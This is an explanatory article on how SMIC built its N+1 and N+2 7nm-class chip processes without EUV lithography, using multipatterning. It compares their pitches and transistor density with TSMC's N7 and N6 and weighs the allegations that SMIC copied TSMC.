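# SMIC's N+1 and N+2 processes: making 7nm-class chips without EUV lithography

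## How TSMC made 7nm chips without EUV, to 2018

N+1 and N+2 are the first two 7nm-class processes of SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that its leading competitors use for their smallest features, so it built both processes around older machines that print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. To make features finer than a DUV machine can print in one pass, a chipmaker works on the same layer several times. This technique, called multipatterning, predates SMIC's processes. In 2018 TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the world's largest contract chipmaker, put its 7nm process, N7, into mass production without using EUV on any layer.

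TSMC and SMIC are foundries, companies that manufacture chips that other companies design. A foundry sells the use of a process, which is a long, fixed sequence of steps that builds transistors on a silicon wafer and then connects them with layers of metal wiring. Most layers begin with lithography, in which a machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating. An etching step then cuts the pattern into the material underneath.

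The transistors in a 7nm process are FinFETs. The channel that carries the current is a thin fin standing up from the silicon, and the gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off, wraps over it. According to Semiconductor Digest's *TSMC's Integrated 16nm FinFET Technology Platform*, controlling the channel from more than one side gives cleaner switching, which allows more current or a lower supply voltage.

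### Why engineers quote pitches

"7nm" names a generation of manufacturing technology, or node. WikiChip, an online reference on chip technology, calls it "simply a commercial name" that represents no dimension of the transistor, so two foundries' "7nm" processes can be rather different. It is more useful to describe a process by its pitches, the distances from one line to the next identical line. Pitches determine how much fits on a chip, and anyone with the right microscope can measure them in a finished product. Here, "7nm-class" means that cell sizes and wire spacings are close to those in the 7nm generation from TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

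Designers assemble a processor from standard cells, which are small ready-made logic blocks of equal height that sit side by side in rows. A cell's width is a whole number of gate pitches (the distance between neighbouring gates), so its area depends on the gate pitch and the cell height. In N7's densest cells, the gate pitch is 57 nm and the cell height is 240 nm, both far larger than 7 nm.

### What one exposure can print

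The limit on a lithography machine comes from optics. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, gives the rule as the Rayleigh criterion. For a dense pattern of equal lines and spaces it reads:

half-pitch = k1 × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process and has a physical minimum of 0.25.

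The DUV machines that matter for 7nm chips are immersion machines, which use a 193 nm laser and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to allow a larger numerical aperture (NA). ASML says its TWINSCAN NXT:2000i has an NA of 1.35, the highest in the industry. With k1 at its minimum of 0.25, the smallest half-pitch from one exposure is 0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35, or about 35.7 nm, which makes the smallest pitch about 71 nm.

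Machines came close to this floor by 2007, when the first model with an NA of 1.35 reached 36.5 nm, according to *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography* (2007). The 38 nm resolution in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* specification, which corresponds to a pitch of 76 nm, is a better guide to everyday production.

A 7nm process needs metal lines about 40 nm apart and fins even closer together, which is too fine for a single DUV exposure. Halving the theoretical single-exposure minimum pitch of 71 nm gives a floor near 36 nm, and quartering it gives one near 18 nm. Starting from a more realistic 76 nm, the floors are 38 and 19 nm. *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (2026) gives a practical limit of 20 nm for quartering and 26 nm for one exposure on a standard EUV machine, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. A DUV machine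 with quartering can therefore print straight parallel lines closer together than a single EUV exposure can, but EUV needs far fewer steps.

### Splitting a pattern over several masks

The most direct way to get past the limit is to expose the layer twice. Electronic Design's *A Look Behind the Mask of Multi-Patterning* describes this method, called litho-etch-litho-etch, as used at the 20nm node. Software splits a layout too dense for one exposure between two masks, so that shapes too close together are on different masks. The foundry prints and etches the first pattern, coats the wafer again, then prints and etches the second pattern into the gaps. Two sets of lines at an 80 nm pitch make one set at 40 nm. Three or four masks can divide a pattern further.

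The weak point is overlay, the accuracy with which one patterning step lines up with the steps before it. Suppose the finished lines should be 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps. If the second exposure lands 3.5 nm to the right, the gaps alternate between 23.5 and 16.5 nm, and neighbouring wires may short together across the narrow ones. *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* (Shilov, 2018) gives 3.5 nm as ASML's overlay requirement for the finished product at 7nm, of which the machine itself could contribute 2.5 nm. Raaijmakers reports that the overlay error of immersion machines fell from 3 nm in 2010 to 1.4 nm in the NXT:2000i. But every extra mask adds a chance of misalignment, and each exposure has its own small error in line width.

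### Letting a film set the spacing

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids the second exposure for the lines themselves. Pflüger, Kline and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS*, set out the sequence:

1. Print a set of lines by ordinary lithography.
2. Coat them evenly with a thin film, one atomic layer at a time.
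3. Etch straight down, which strips the film from the tops of the lines and the floors of the trenches but leaves it standing on the side walls.
4. Dissolve the original lines with a chemical that spares the film.

Each printed line has two side walls, so it leaves two thin lines (spacers) at half the original pitch. Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the last three steps, using the first round's spacers as the starting lines. Pflüger and colleagues worked with wafers on which SAQP reduced a printed pitch of 128 nm to 32 nm.

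The thickness of a film sets the position of the new lines, so no second mask has to be aligned with the first. But the method can introduce a different error, called pitch walking, in which the distances between lines alternate between too large and too small. Let P be the printed pitch, w the width of the printed line and s the thickness of the first film. One gap forms where the printed line stood and another forms in the old trench, and they differ by 2w − P + 2s. The gaps are equal only if w = P/2 − s. For example, with a printed pitch of 128 nm and a 16 nm film, the printed line must be exactly 48 nm wide. If it is 49 nm wide, the two gaps differ by 2 nm, which is a large error when the final pitch is 32 nm. SAQP adds another kind of gap, which depends on the thickness of the first film, so an error in that thickness also affects the spacing.

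Uneven spacing can also affect the height of fins. Pflüger and colleagues note that when the lines serve as a mask for etching fins, small variations in the distance between them can cause large variations in etch depth, which sets the fin height. Pitch walk is also hard to measure. They used an X-ray method on a wafer where the focus and exposure were deliberately varied from one row of test patterns to the next. The method tracked the resulting pitch walk, but with an uncertainty of 0.5 to 2 nm.

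Good control is still possible. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a process that started with an immersion pattern at a 90 nm pitch and produced fins at a 22.5 nm pitch, tighter than in any 7nm foundry process. It needed two film depositions, a plasma etch after each, two different plasmas to remove the sacrificial lines, an acid clean in between, and a final etch into the silicon. The finished fins had an average pitch walk of 0.5 nm. Line-edge roughness was harder to bring within specification.

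Spacers also form only long parallel lines, which join into loops where the film ran around the end of a printed line. Circuits need wires that start and stop in particular places, so the foundry exposes the layer again through a cut mask to open small windows over the unwanted stretches, then etches those stretches away. If the windows are too close together for one exposure, the layer needs two or more cut masks.

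The cuts make overlay matter again. With lines and gaps of equal width at a 40 nm pitch, a window whose edges fall in the middle of the gaps has a margin of 10 nm on each side. At a 30 nm pitch the margin is 7.5 nm. Misalignment, errors in the window's size and the rounding of its corners all have to fit within that margin, or the cut will leave part of the line behind or remove part of the neighbouring one. In SAQP a single exposure produces the lines, so the alignment problem lies in the cuts and in fitting the layer to those above and below. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* misleadingly describes SAQP as four layers of lithography that have to line up.

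### TSMC's N7

TSMC presented its 7nm process in December 2016 at IEDM, an annual conference on electron devices. *A 7nm CMOS platform technology featuring 4th generation FinFET transistors* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) described a bitcell, the circuit that stores one bit of on-chip memory, of 0.027 µm². About 37 million bitcells of that size fit on a square millimetre, leaving aside the circuits that read and write them. *IEDM 2016* (Jones, 2016) reported that TSMC had also tried EUV against multipatterning on metal layers and on vias (the vertical connections between them), and got comparable memory yields (the share of chips that work). TSMC nevertheless made all the test chips in TSMC's paper with immersion DUV, and its presenter confirmed that the company was only testing EUV at 7nm (McLellan, 2016, *IEDM*).

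TSMC began trial production of N7, its 7nm process, in April 2017 and volume production in the second quarter of 2018. According to its 2017 annual report, more than 95% of its 7nm tools were compatible with its 10nm process, so it did not need a new factory's worth of equipment. N7 is therefore only a partial precedent for SMIC. It shows that DUV machines are enough for a 7nm process, but TSMC already had a 10nm process running on nearly the same tools.

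WikiChip lists the following pitches and patterning methods for N7.

| Layer | Pitch | Patterning |
|---|---|---|
| Fins | 30 nm | SAQP |
| Gates | 57 nm | SADP |
| Metal 0 to 4 | 40 nm | SADP |
| Metal 5 to 9 | 76 nm | Single exposure |
| Metal 10 | 124 nm | Single exposure |
| Metal 11 and 12 | 720 nm | Single exposure |

TSMC's metal pitches are close to the optical limits. The middle metal layers have a 76 nm pitch, the smallest that a machine with 38 nm resolution can print in one exposure. The finest layers have a 40 nm pitch, just above the 38 nm that SADP can reach by halving 76 nm. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm* explains that TSMC stopped shrinking the wiring at 40 nm to stay within double patterning. Only the fins needed pitch quartering. Between the 10nm and 7nm processes, the finest metal pitch shrank only from 42 to 40 nm, while the gate pitch shrank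 from 66 to 57 nm.

Sources disagree on some N7 figures. Jones had heard of a gate pitch of 54 nm, but WikiChip Fuse gives 57 nm and explains that TSMC reported tighter pitches at the conference than it used in its actual cells. Jones also put metal 5 to 9 at 1.6 times the minimum pitch, or 64 nm, which would require double patterning. McLellan noted 1.9 times at the same talk, which gives WikiChip's 76 nm. The fin pitch is less settled. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, write that the usual figure for N7 is 33 nm, and they measured 34 nm in a chip on N6, a later TSMC process that kept N7's pitches. All three values are below the SADP floor, so the fins needed SAQP. Shilov (2018), in *TSMC Kicks Off Volume Production of 7nm Chips*, wrote of "triple and quadruple patterning", which seems to imply more multiple patterning than WikiChip's table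 shows. The table omits contacts, vias and cut masks, which may account for the difference.

Transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), summarises the cell dimensions in one number. The usual formula, which Ahmad and Wagner describe, averages the densities of two standard cells, giving 60% weight to a simple logic gate (a two-input NAND) and 40% to a larger storage cell (a scan flip-flop). WikiChip calculates 91.2 MTr/mm² for N7's dense cells. TSMC also offered faster cells, 300 nm tall with a gate pitch of 64 nm, at about 65 MTr/mm². The difference matches the cell dimensions, since gate pitch times height for the dense cells (57 × 240) is 71% of that for the faster cells (64 × 300), and 71% of 91.2 is 65.

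Density depends on cell design as well as pitch. A NAND gate has four transistors and needs two gate pitches, plus a diffusion break to isolate it from the next cell. A single break adds one gate pitch and a double break adds two. At N7's dimensions, the same gate made with the same lithography reaches 97 MTr/mm² with a single break and 73 MTr/mm² with a double break. Cell height also affects density. TSMC claimed 1.63 times the density of its 10nm process, and Jones calculated that tighter pitches explained only a factor of 1.3. The rest came from reducing the cell height from 7.5 metal tracks to 6.

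TSMC lost little density by leaving out EUV in this generation. Samsung used EUV for its 7nm process, which has a finest metal pitch of 36 nm and a bitcell of 0.026 µm², according to WikiChip, both slightly smaller than N7's. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, also planned a 7nm process using DUV, with SAQP for the transistors and double patterning for the wiring, but it suspended the work in August 2018, before mass production. TSMC had received more than 40 finished designs for N7 by the end of 2018, and Huawei's Kirin 980 phone chip was among the first products. TSMC brought EUV into its 7nm family only after N7, with N7+ and N6.

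## N+1: from SMIC's announcement to the bitcoin-mining chip, 2019 to 2022

TSMC had a working 10nm process when it moved to N7, whereas SMIC's most advanced process was 14nm, its first with FinFETs, which it had only just begun to sell. In its results for the last quarter of 2019, SMIC (2020) reported that 14nm had entered mass production and brought in 1.0% of wafer revenue. A Gartner analyst quoted in Caixin Global's *Leading Chipmaker Ramps Up Next Generation Production as Investors Buy In* (2020) put the quarter's output at about 1,000 wafers, or 500,000 chips.

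### What SMIC announced

Liang Mong Song, one of SMIC's two chief executives, described N+1 to analysts on 14 February 2020. The name meant the generation after 14nm. Liang said that N+1 gave 20% more performance than 14nm and used 57% less power, and that it reduced the area of logic circuits by 63% and of a whole chip by 55%. A first customer design had gone to the factory in late 2019, and he expected limited production in the last quarter of 2020.

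Two sources differ on the area figures. Alpha Spread's *Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp Earnings Call Transcript* gives the logic area as "reduced to 63%" and the chip area as "reduced to 55%". CDRinfo's *China's SMIC Says Its N-1 Production Process Could Partially Compete* (2020) quotes the same answer without the "to", which would leave 37% of the logic area rather than 63%. CDRinfo's version is almost certainly right, because memory and input/output circuits usually shrink less than logic, so a whole chip should shrink less than its logic. On Alpha Spread's wording, it would shrink more.

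Liang also said N+1 was "very close to 7" in power and area but performed worse than other companies' 7nm processes, for which the market benchmark was a performance improvement of about 35%. If that benchmark is also measured against 14nm, N+1 was about 11% slower than a typical 7nm process (1.20 / 1.35 = 0.89). SMIC was aiming at low-cost chips, and Liang said N+1 needed around 10 fewer masks than a normal 7nm process.

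Shilov (2020), in *SMIC Details Its N+1 Process Technology*, quoted an SMIC spokesperson as saying that N+1 could cut costs by "about 10 percent relative to 7nm". The rest of the quotation closely matches Liang's answer, so the 10 percent is probably a garbled version of the 10 masks.

Some outlets had reported that SMIC was preparing a 7nm process. Gu (2020), in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*, called those reports incorrect, and Shilov wrote that SMIC wanted to make clear that N+1 was not a 7nm technology. Liang was less categorical on the call. He never gave N+1 its own nanometer figure, but he told analysts they could call it close to 7nm in two of three respects.

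Shilov also wrote, incorrectly, that the following process, N+2, would use EUV and that SMIC had acquired an EUV machine but not installed it. Asked about EUV on the call, Liang said that SMIC had no plans to use it for N+1 or N+2, but would move a few layers of N+2 to it if it became available. Zhang (2020) reported in *SMIC Chairman* that SMIC ordered an EUV machine in early 2018 for about $120 million, with delivery due in late 2019, but the Dutch government did not issue ASML a new export licence and the machine never arrived.

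Liang said that N+2 would match N+1 in power and area and differ only in performance, and that N+1 would be the cheaper version.

### A test chip, a trade rule and a letter

Innosilicon, a Chinese firm that designs chips and circuit blocks for other companies, was the first to announce a chip on N+1. It said in October 2020 that the chip had passed all its function tests (Innosilicon, 2020). It also said that it had spent tens of millions of yuan on design work since 2019, while N+1 had "yet to mature", and that repeated rounds of testing had helped SMIC overcome a bottleneck in yield. Passing function tests shows that a process can make working circuits, but not how many of the chips on each wafer work.

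On 18 December 2020 the US Commerce Department added SMIC to its Entity List, citing links with China's military, which SMIC denies. Suppliers then needed a licence to sell SMIC anything covered by US export rules. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), the department would presume denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers and below, including EUV, and would decide other applications case by case.

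The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* points out that the rule does not specify which items the word "uniquely" covers. It would seem to exclude a machine also used for 14nm chips, and SMIC had told analysts in mid-2020 that much of its 14nm equipment could make more advanced chips, according to Bloomberg's *China's Top Chipmaker Makes Big Tech Advances Despite US Curbs* (2022). So the strictest part of the rule covered EUV, which SMIC had already failed to get, and left room for licences on the DUV machines that N+1 needed.

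The same month, Liang wrote to SMIC's board offering to resign. He had learned only days before that the company was about to appoint Chiang Shang-yi, his former superior at TSMC, as vice chairman. Zafar's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* prints the letter in translation. In it, Liang also wrote that the 28nm, 14nm, 12nm and N+1 processes had all entered mass production, that development of "7nm" was complete, and that trial production would start in April 2021.

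Liang was defending his record, and "mass production" may have been an overstatement, since Innosilicon had announced its first working chip only two months earlier. But he clearly counted N+1 and "7nm" as separate processes, and by "7nm" he presumably meant N+2. Liang did not leave in the end, and DigiTimes still described him as co-CEO in October 2022.

### The MinerVa chip

SMIC did not publicly announce a 7nm product. The evidence for one came from TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and sells its analysis. TechInsights bought a bitcoin-mining machine on the open market, examined its processor, and reported in July 2022 that SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology" to make the chip (TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*).

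The seller was MinerVa Semiconductor, a little-known company. According to Asia Times, it is registered in Canada and has three Chinese directors. The chip measures 4.6 × 4.2 mm, or 19.3 mm². SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* reports that each machine holds three boards of 120 chips and draws 3,300 W, or about 9 W per chip.

The teardown and two other sources make a solid case that SMIC manufactured the chip. MinerVa's website advertised a 7nm chip and dated mass production to July 2021, but did not name the manufacturer. However, Asia Times found that Compute North, an American company that hosts mining machines, had described the miner in April 2021 as using "the latest SMIC 7nm chip". A person familiar with the matter also confirmed TechInsights' report to Bloomberg.

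According to Compute North's post, the machine had previously been available only to private industrial clients, so some chips must have existed before April 2021. MinerVa's July date is therefore better understood as the start of larger volumes.

Those volumes could still have been small. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for at most about 3,600 of these chips, which would fill about ten machines if every chip worked. A thousand wafers, SMIC's estimated output in its first quarter of 14nm production, would fill about 10,000 machines. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, a Q&A for TechInsights, Abt expected SMIC's 7nm capacity to be "very limited".

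A mining chip is about the easiest product to make on an immature process. Bitcoin miners race to find a number that gives a result below a set target when put through a fixed calculation called a hash. They can only find it by guessing, so the chip repeats the calculation with different inputs. A designer can therefore draw one small circuit and copy it across the chip.

The guesses don't depend on each other, so a chip that comes out slower than its neighbours just makes fewer of them. In a phone processor, the parts have to work in step, so a slow one can slow down or ruin the whole chip. TechInsights judged the mining chip less sensitive to process variation, and Clarke, in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, adds that its logic used transistors with a higher threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on. A higher threshold reduces the current that leaks through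 when the transistor is off, but makes the transistor somewhat slower. The chip's small size also helps, because a single defect spoils less silicon.

Finally, mining needs very little memory, so the mining chip did not show whether SMIC could reliably make the millions of memory cells (bitcells) in a phone processor. Bitcells are built from some of the smallest transistors on the chip, and a process that makes good logic may still fail to make them reliably.

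### N+1 or N+2?

Reports from 2022 disagree about which process TechInsights had found in the miner. SemiAnalysis, which drew attention to the discovery, called it N+2. 3DTested was unsure in *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*. TechInsights called it N+1 in the title of a later report, listed in its *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, and has used that name since.

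The mining chip was made on N+1, although SemiAnalysis identified the process as N+2. SMIC had indicated that N+1 was not 7nm, and Liang's letter listed 7nm separately, so SemiAnalysis had reason to take a 7nm SMIC chip for N+2. But if N+2 only began trial production in April 2021, it could hardly have been used for a mining machine that private clients already had by then. TechInsights later used the name N+2 for SMIC's second-generation 7nm process, which it found in Huawei's Kirin 9000s phone chip in 2023. SemiAnalysis now also uses N+2 for the process behind Huawei's phone chips.

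### Was it really 7nm?

TechInsights qualified its own discovery, saying that a "true 7nm process" needs both scaled logic and scaled memory bitcells and that the mining chip probably demonstrated only the logic. It called the chip a possible "steppingstone". The doubt about memory is a fair reason not to treat N+1 as a finished process for phones or computers, but it has little bearing on how small SMIC's logic was.

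Before the teardown, many in the industry had expected N+1 to be closer to 10nm. eeNews Europe's *China's Innosilicon tapes out on SMIC's 'nearly-7nm' process* took this view in 2020, based on SMIC's own figures, and *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* (Clarke, 2022) repeated it. The measurements partly support this view. Using TechInsights' data, *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (Jones, 2022) found that N+1's gate pitch and second-layer metal pitch matched those of TSMC's 10nm process, and that its fin pitch was wider than TSMC's.

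Yet Jones put N+1's density at 89 MTr/mm², almost the same as N7's 91.2. SMIC had made up for the wide pitches through its cell design. The cells were six metal tracks tall, a height TSMC reached only at 7nm, and they used a single diffusion break, which N7 lacked.

A rough calculation shows how much the single break contributes to N+1's density. Jones did not publish N+1's pitches, so the calculation uses those of TSMC's 10nm process, which has a gate pitch of 66 nm and a finest metal pitch of 42 nm. A six-track cell is then 252 nm tall. A NAND gate with a single break is three gate pitches wide, which gives 80 MTr/mm², compared with 73 MTr/mm² for N7's double-break version. The density formula also includes a flip-flop, which is so much wider that saving one gate pitch barely changes its density. N7's overall density implies about 118 MTr/mm² for its flip-flop, and the same cell at N+1's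 assumed dimensions would have 97 MTr/mm². Weighting the NAND gate at 60% and the flip-flop at 40% gives N+1 a density of 87 MTr/mm², close to Jones's figure. With a double break, it would be only 75 MTr/mm².

N+1 matched N7 on the standard measure, but it was slightly better for the smallest gates and clearly worse for large cells. A design with many flip-flops would take up more room on N+1 than on N7.

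Jones thought the wide gate pitch was a sign of trouble and suspected that SMIC had kept it wide to get acceptable performance. The pitch must hold the gate, the contact beside it and the insulating spacers between them. A narrower contact has higher electrical resistance, and thinner spacers increase the unwanted capacitance between gate and contact. Either change slows the transistor. Jones's suspicion would fit Liang's admission that N+1 was slower than other 7nm processes. The looser pitches may also explain some of the masks that Liang said N+1 saved.

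TechInsights later reached a similar conclusion, Clarke reports. It grouped N+1 with the 7nm processes of Intel, TSMC and Samsung because of its cell height and width, but noted that its fin, gate and metal pitches were more relaxed. Jones's description of N+1 as a 7nm "class" process is right on cell size and density, although its pitches are those of the previous generation.

TechInsights was also impressed that SMIC had taken only two years to get from 14nm to 7nm, compared with three for TSMC from 16nm and five for Samsung from 14nm. These figures measure the time between products, not development time. SMIC's first N+1 design went to the factory in the same quarter that its 14nm process entered mass production, so the two projects overlapped. Abt says SMIC had been working on 7nm for many years.

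### Was it a copy of TSMC's process?

The copying allegation began with SemiAnalysis, which wrote that "initial images suggest it is a close copy of TSMC 7nm process technology" and credited a TechInsights product brief. Other reports went further. Zafar's *China's Largest Chipmaker Copied TSMC's Chip Designs Say Reports* relayed a claim in Taiwan's *United Daily News* that the two companies' 7nm chips were virtually the same. Later, heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeated the "close copy" line about N+2, a different process. After further analysis, TechInsights itself used the milder phrase "many similarities".

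People had reason to believe the allegation, because TSMC had already fought SMIC in court over trade secrets. SMIC paid $135 million under a 2005 settlement, and TSMC sued again in California the next year, alleging that SMIC had misappropriated its secrets and breached that settlement. According to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*, a jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade-secret claims. TSMC (2009) then announced a second settlement, for another $200 million in cash, and CNIPA's *Chip Makers Reach Another Court Settlement* adds that SMIC also gave TSMC stock and warrants that could amount to 10% of the company.

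Liang worked at TSMC for nearly 20 years and was a key figure in its FinFET development, according to AppleInsider's *Former TSMC engineer gave secret process technology to Samsung, court rules*. He later joined Samsung, and TSMC took him to court. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from disclosing TSMC's secrets and from working for Samsung until the end of that year, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). AppleInsider says the court found that he had leaked secrets, but Zafar says TSMC failed to prove it. Liang joined SMIC in 2017 and, by Zafar's account, brought a team of 200 engineers with him.

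This history makes copying more plausible, but it is not evidence about N+1. Liang left TSMC in 2008 or 2009, years before it developed N7, so he could have taken general knowledge of how TSMC builds FinFETs but not the N7 process itself. Engineers who left later may have known more.

The teardown cannot settle the matter either. It shows the structures, materials and dimensions of a finished chip, but Abt says a teardown cannot even identify the machines that made it. Much of what a foundry keeps secret is its recipe, such as the gases, temperatures and timings of each step. Two companies can also arrive at similar structures without stealing secrets, because they buy similar machines and face the same optical limits. SMIC could also have measured N7 by opening a phone.

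Similarity can still count as supporting evidence. PhoneArena's *Court rules that Samsung stole trade secrets from TSMC* reports that the court in Liang's case saw evidence that Samsung's chips had grown extremely similar to TSMC's over several generations. TSMC's 2006 suit against SMIC offered much stronger evidence, alleging that SMIC had copied its documents "typographical error for typographical error". Nobody has published evidence of that kind about N+1.

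Jones accepted that SMIC may have adopted parts of N7 but saw many differences. All the pitches he compared were wider in N+1 than in N7. N+1 also has a single diffusion break, which SMIC cannot have taken from N7 because N7 did not have one, although TSMC's later N7+ did. "Close copy" is too strong, since N+1 differs from N7 in its pitches and cell layout. It remains unknown whether SMIC used TSMC's secrets to develop N+1.

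## N+2 measured against TSMC's N7, 2023 to 2024

N+2 came to public notice in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone launched on 29 August 2023. The phone brought Huawei back into 5G phones three years after American export rules had cut it off from TSMC. The Washington think tank CSIS's analysis *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* traces the cut-off to two 2020 rules that stopped chipmakers anywhere from using American technology to make chips for Huawei. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019, and early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million.

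### The Kirin 9000s

The phone's processor was the Kirin 9000s, designed by Huawei's chip arm, HiSilicon. In September 2023 TechInsights took one apart in its Ottawa laboratory and concluded from features on the die (the piece of silicon) that SMIC had made it. The die measured 107 mm². Its smallest features were finer than those of SMIC's 14nm process but coarser than those TechInsights had seen in 5nm chips. TechInsights then measured the gate, fin and lower metal pitches and classified the process as 7nm.

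TechInsights identified the process as N+2. *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes it as the most advanced non-EUV process supporting a full system-on-chip, including bitcells, that the firm had found in commercial use at a Chinese foundry. It had been unclear from the MinerVa mining chip whether SMIC's 7nm-class technology could support a full system-on-chip.

A phone processor puts CPU cores, a graphics processor, an AI processor and a modem on one die, and they need fast memory close by. In the Kirin 9020, a later N+2 chip, the two largest shared caches hold 10 and 8 MiB by Ahmad and Wagner's count, or about 151 million bitcells in total. Designers add spare cells to replace a few bad ones, but a process that produces many bad cells exhausts the spares, so a foundry with such a process can sell mining chips but not phone processors.

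Huawei kept using N+2 for its next phone chips, the Kirin 9010 and then the Kirin 9020 in the Mate 70 Pro of 2024. TechInsights had expected a 5nm-class chip in that phone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall*. Instead it found a larger die, of 136.6 mm², still made on N+2. Wccftech's *Huawei Kirin 9020 continues to use SMIC 7nm process* quotes TechInsights as finding the same minimum features and critical dimensions as in the Kirin 9000s, so the same measurements apply to all these chips.

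### Pitches and cell height

The best public figures for N+2 come from a teardown of a chip made on its successor, N+3, SMIC's third 7nm-class process. Ahmad and Wagner measured the chip in June 2026 and gave most of the changes from N+2 as percentages. They state N+2's cell height directly, as 252 nm. N+3's gate pitch is 57 nm, which they report as a 9.5% shrink, so N+2's was about 63 nm (57 / 0.905). The same calculation gives a pitch of about 40 nm for N+2's lowest metal layer and 42 nm for each of the next two.

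These derived figures are consistent with each other. Ahmad and Wagner say that N+2 has three metal 1 lines for every two gates, and three times 42 nm equals twice 63 nm. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* describes cells six tracks tall, and six metal 2 tracks at 42 nm make 252 nm. In the Sino Defence Forum thread *Chinese semiconductor industry*, huemens and hvpc relay figures from a paid TechInsights report, giving a gate pitch of 63 nm, a metal 2 pitch of 42 nm and a cell height of 252 nm. Forum posts are weak evidence by themselves, but these figures match those from a separate source to the nanometre.

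The table lists these figures alongside those for N7 and for N6, which TSMC makes partly with EUV. Ahmad and Wagner compared N+3 with N6 to see the effect of export controls, because they regard the two processes as similar and TSMC is free to buy the most advanced equipment.

| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | TSMC N7 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 33 nm (forum post) | 30 nm (33 nm in some sources) | 34 nm |
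| Gate pitch | 63 nm (derived) | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 240 nm | 240 nm |
| Metal 0 | 40 nm (derived) | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Metal 1 | 42 nm (derived) | 40 nm | 57 nm (derived) |
| Metal 2 | 42 nm (derived) | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Metal 3 | 44 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Diffusion break | Single | Double | Single |
| Density, MTr/mm² | 93 (derived) | 91 | 108 |

N+2's gates are about 10% further apart than N7's, and its metal wires are spaced the same or slightly further apart. All the metal pitches are above 38 nm, the smallest that double patterning can make, so SMIC probably needed pitch quartering only for the fins, as TSMC did.

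The metal 1 row is unusual. WikiChip's 40 nm for N7 is probably the smallest pitch that the design rules allow, while the N6 chip has one metal 1 wire per gate. SMIC uses three wires for every two gates, which gives designers more places to run a wire inside a cell. Ahmad and Wagner note that this also complicates layout and patterning.

Multiplying gate pitch by cell height gives a unit of cell area. This unit is 15,876 nm² for N+2 (63 nm × 252 nm) and 13,680 nm² for N7 (57 nm × 240 nm), which makes N+2's 16% larger.

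### Why N+2 still matches N7 in density

The two processes also isolate neighbouring cells differently. TechInsights found single diffusion breaks in the Kirin 9000s. N7 uses double breaks, according to Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, and TSMC moved to single ones in N6.

Two calculations support this account of N7. At N7's dimensions, the standard density formula gives 90.6 MTr/mm² with double breaks, close to WikiChip's 91.2, and 107.7 with single breaks. Switching to single breaks therefore raises the calculated density by 19%. WikiChip's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* reports a similar gain for N6, which could fit 18% more into the same area through new rules for how neighbouring cells meet, with N7's design rules otherwise unchanged.

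The diffusion break matters most in small cells. A two-input NAND gate covers 3 × 15,876, or about 47,600 nm², on N+2. On N7, the double break makes the cell one gate pitch wider, so it covers 4 × 13,680, or about 54,700 nm². SMIC's cell is 13% smaller, even though each gate pitch of its width takes up 16% more area.

Jones (2018), in *7nm, 5nm and 3nm Logic, current and projected processes*, gives the width of a scan flip-flop as 19 gate pitches with a single diffusion break and 20 with a double break. This 5% saving doesn't make up for N+2's looser dimensions, and its flip-flop is 10% larger than N7's. SMIC's cells are smaller than TSMC's equivalents up to a width of six gate pitches on N+2, and larger beyond that.

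Counting four transistors in the NAND gate and 32 in the flip-flop, as Angstronomics does, N+2's density is:

0.6 × 4 / 0.0476 µm² + 0.4 × 32 / 0.3016 µm² ≈ 93 transistors per µm²

N+2 has a density of 93 MTr/mm², about 2% more than N7 but 86% of N6's 107.7 MTr/mm². N+2 and N6 both use single diffusion breaks, so the 16% difference in unit area applies to every cell.

*China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) called N+2 "a true 7nm process in terms of density", which is fair if N7 is the standard. The forum post's estimate of up to about 104 MTr/mm² is based on the claim that the measured dimensions make N+2 about 15% denser than N+1, but the dimensions in the same post make it only about 5% denser. They give N+1 a gate pitch of 63 nm and a cell height of 264 nm, which works out to 89 MTr/mm², exactly Jones's published figure for N+1.

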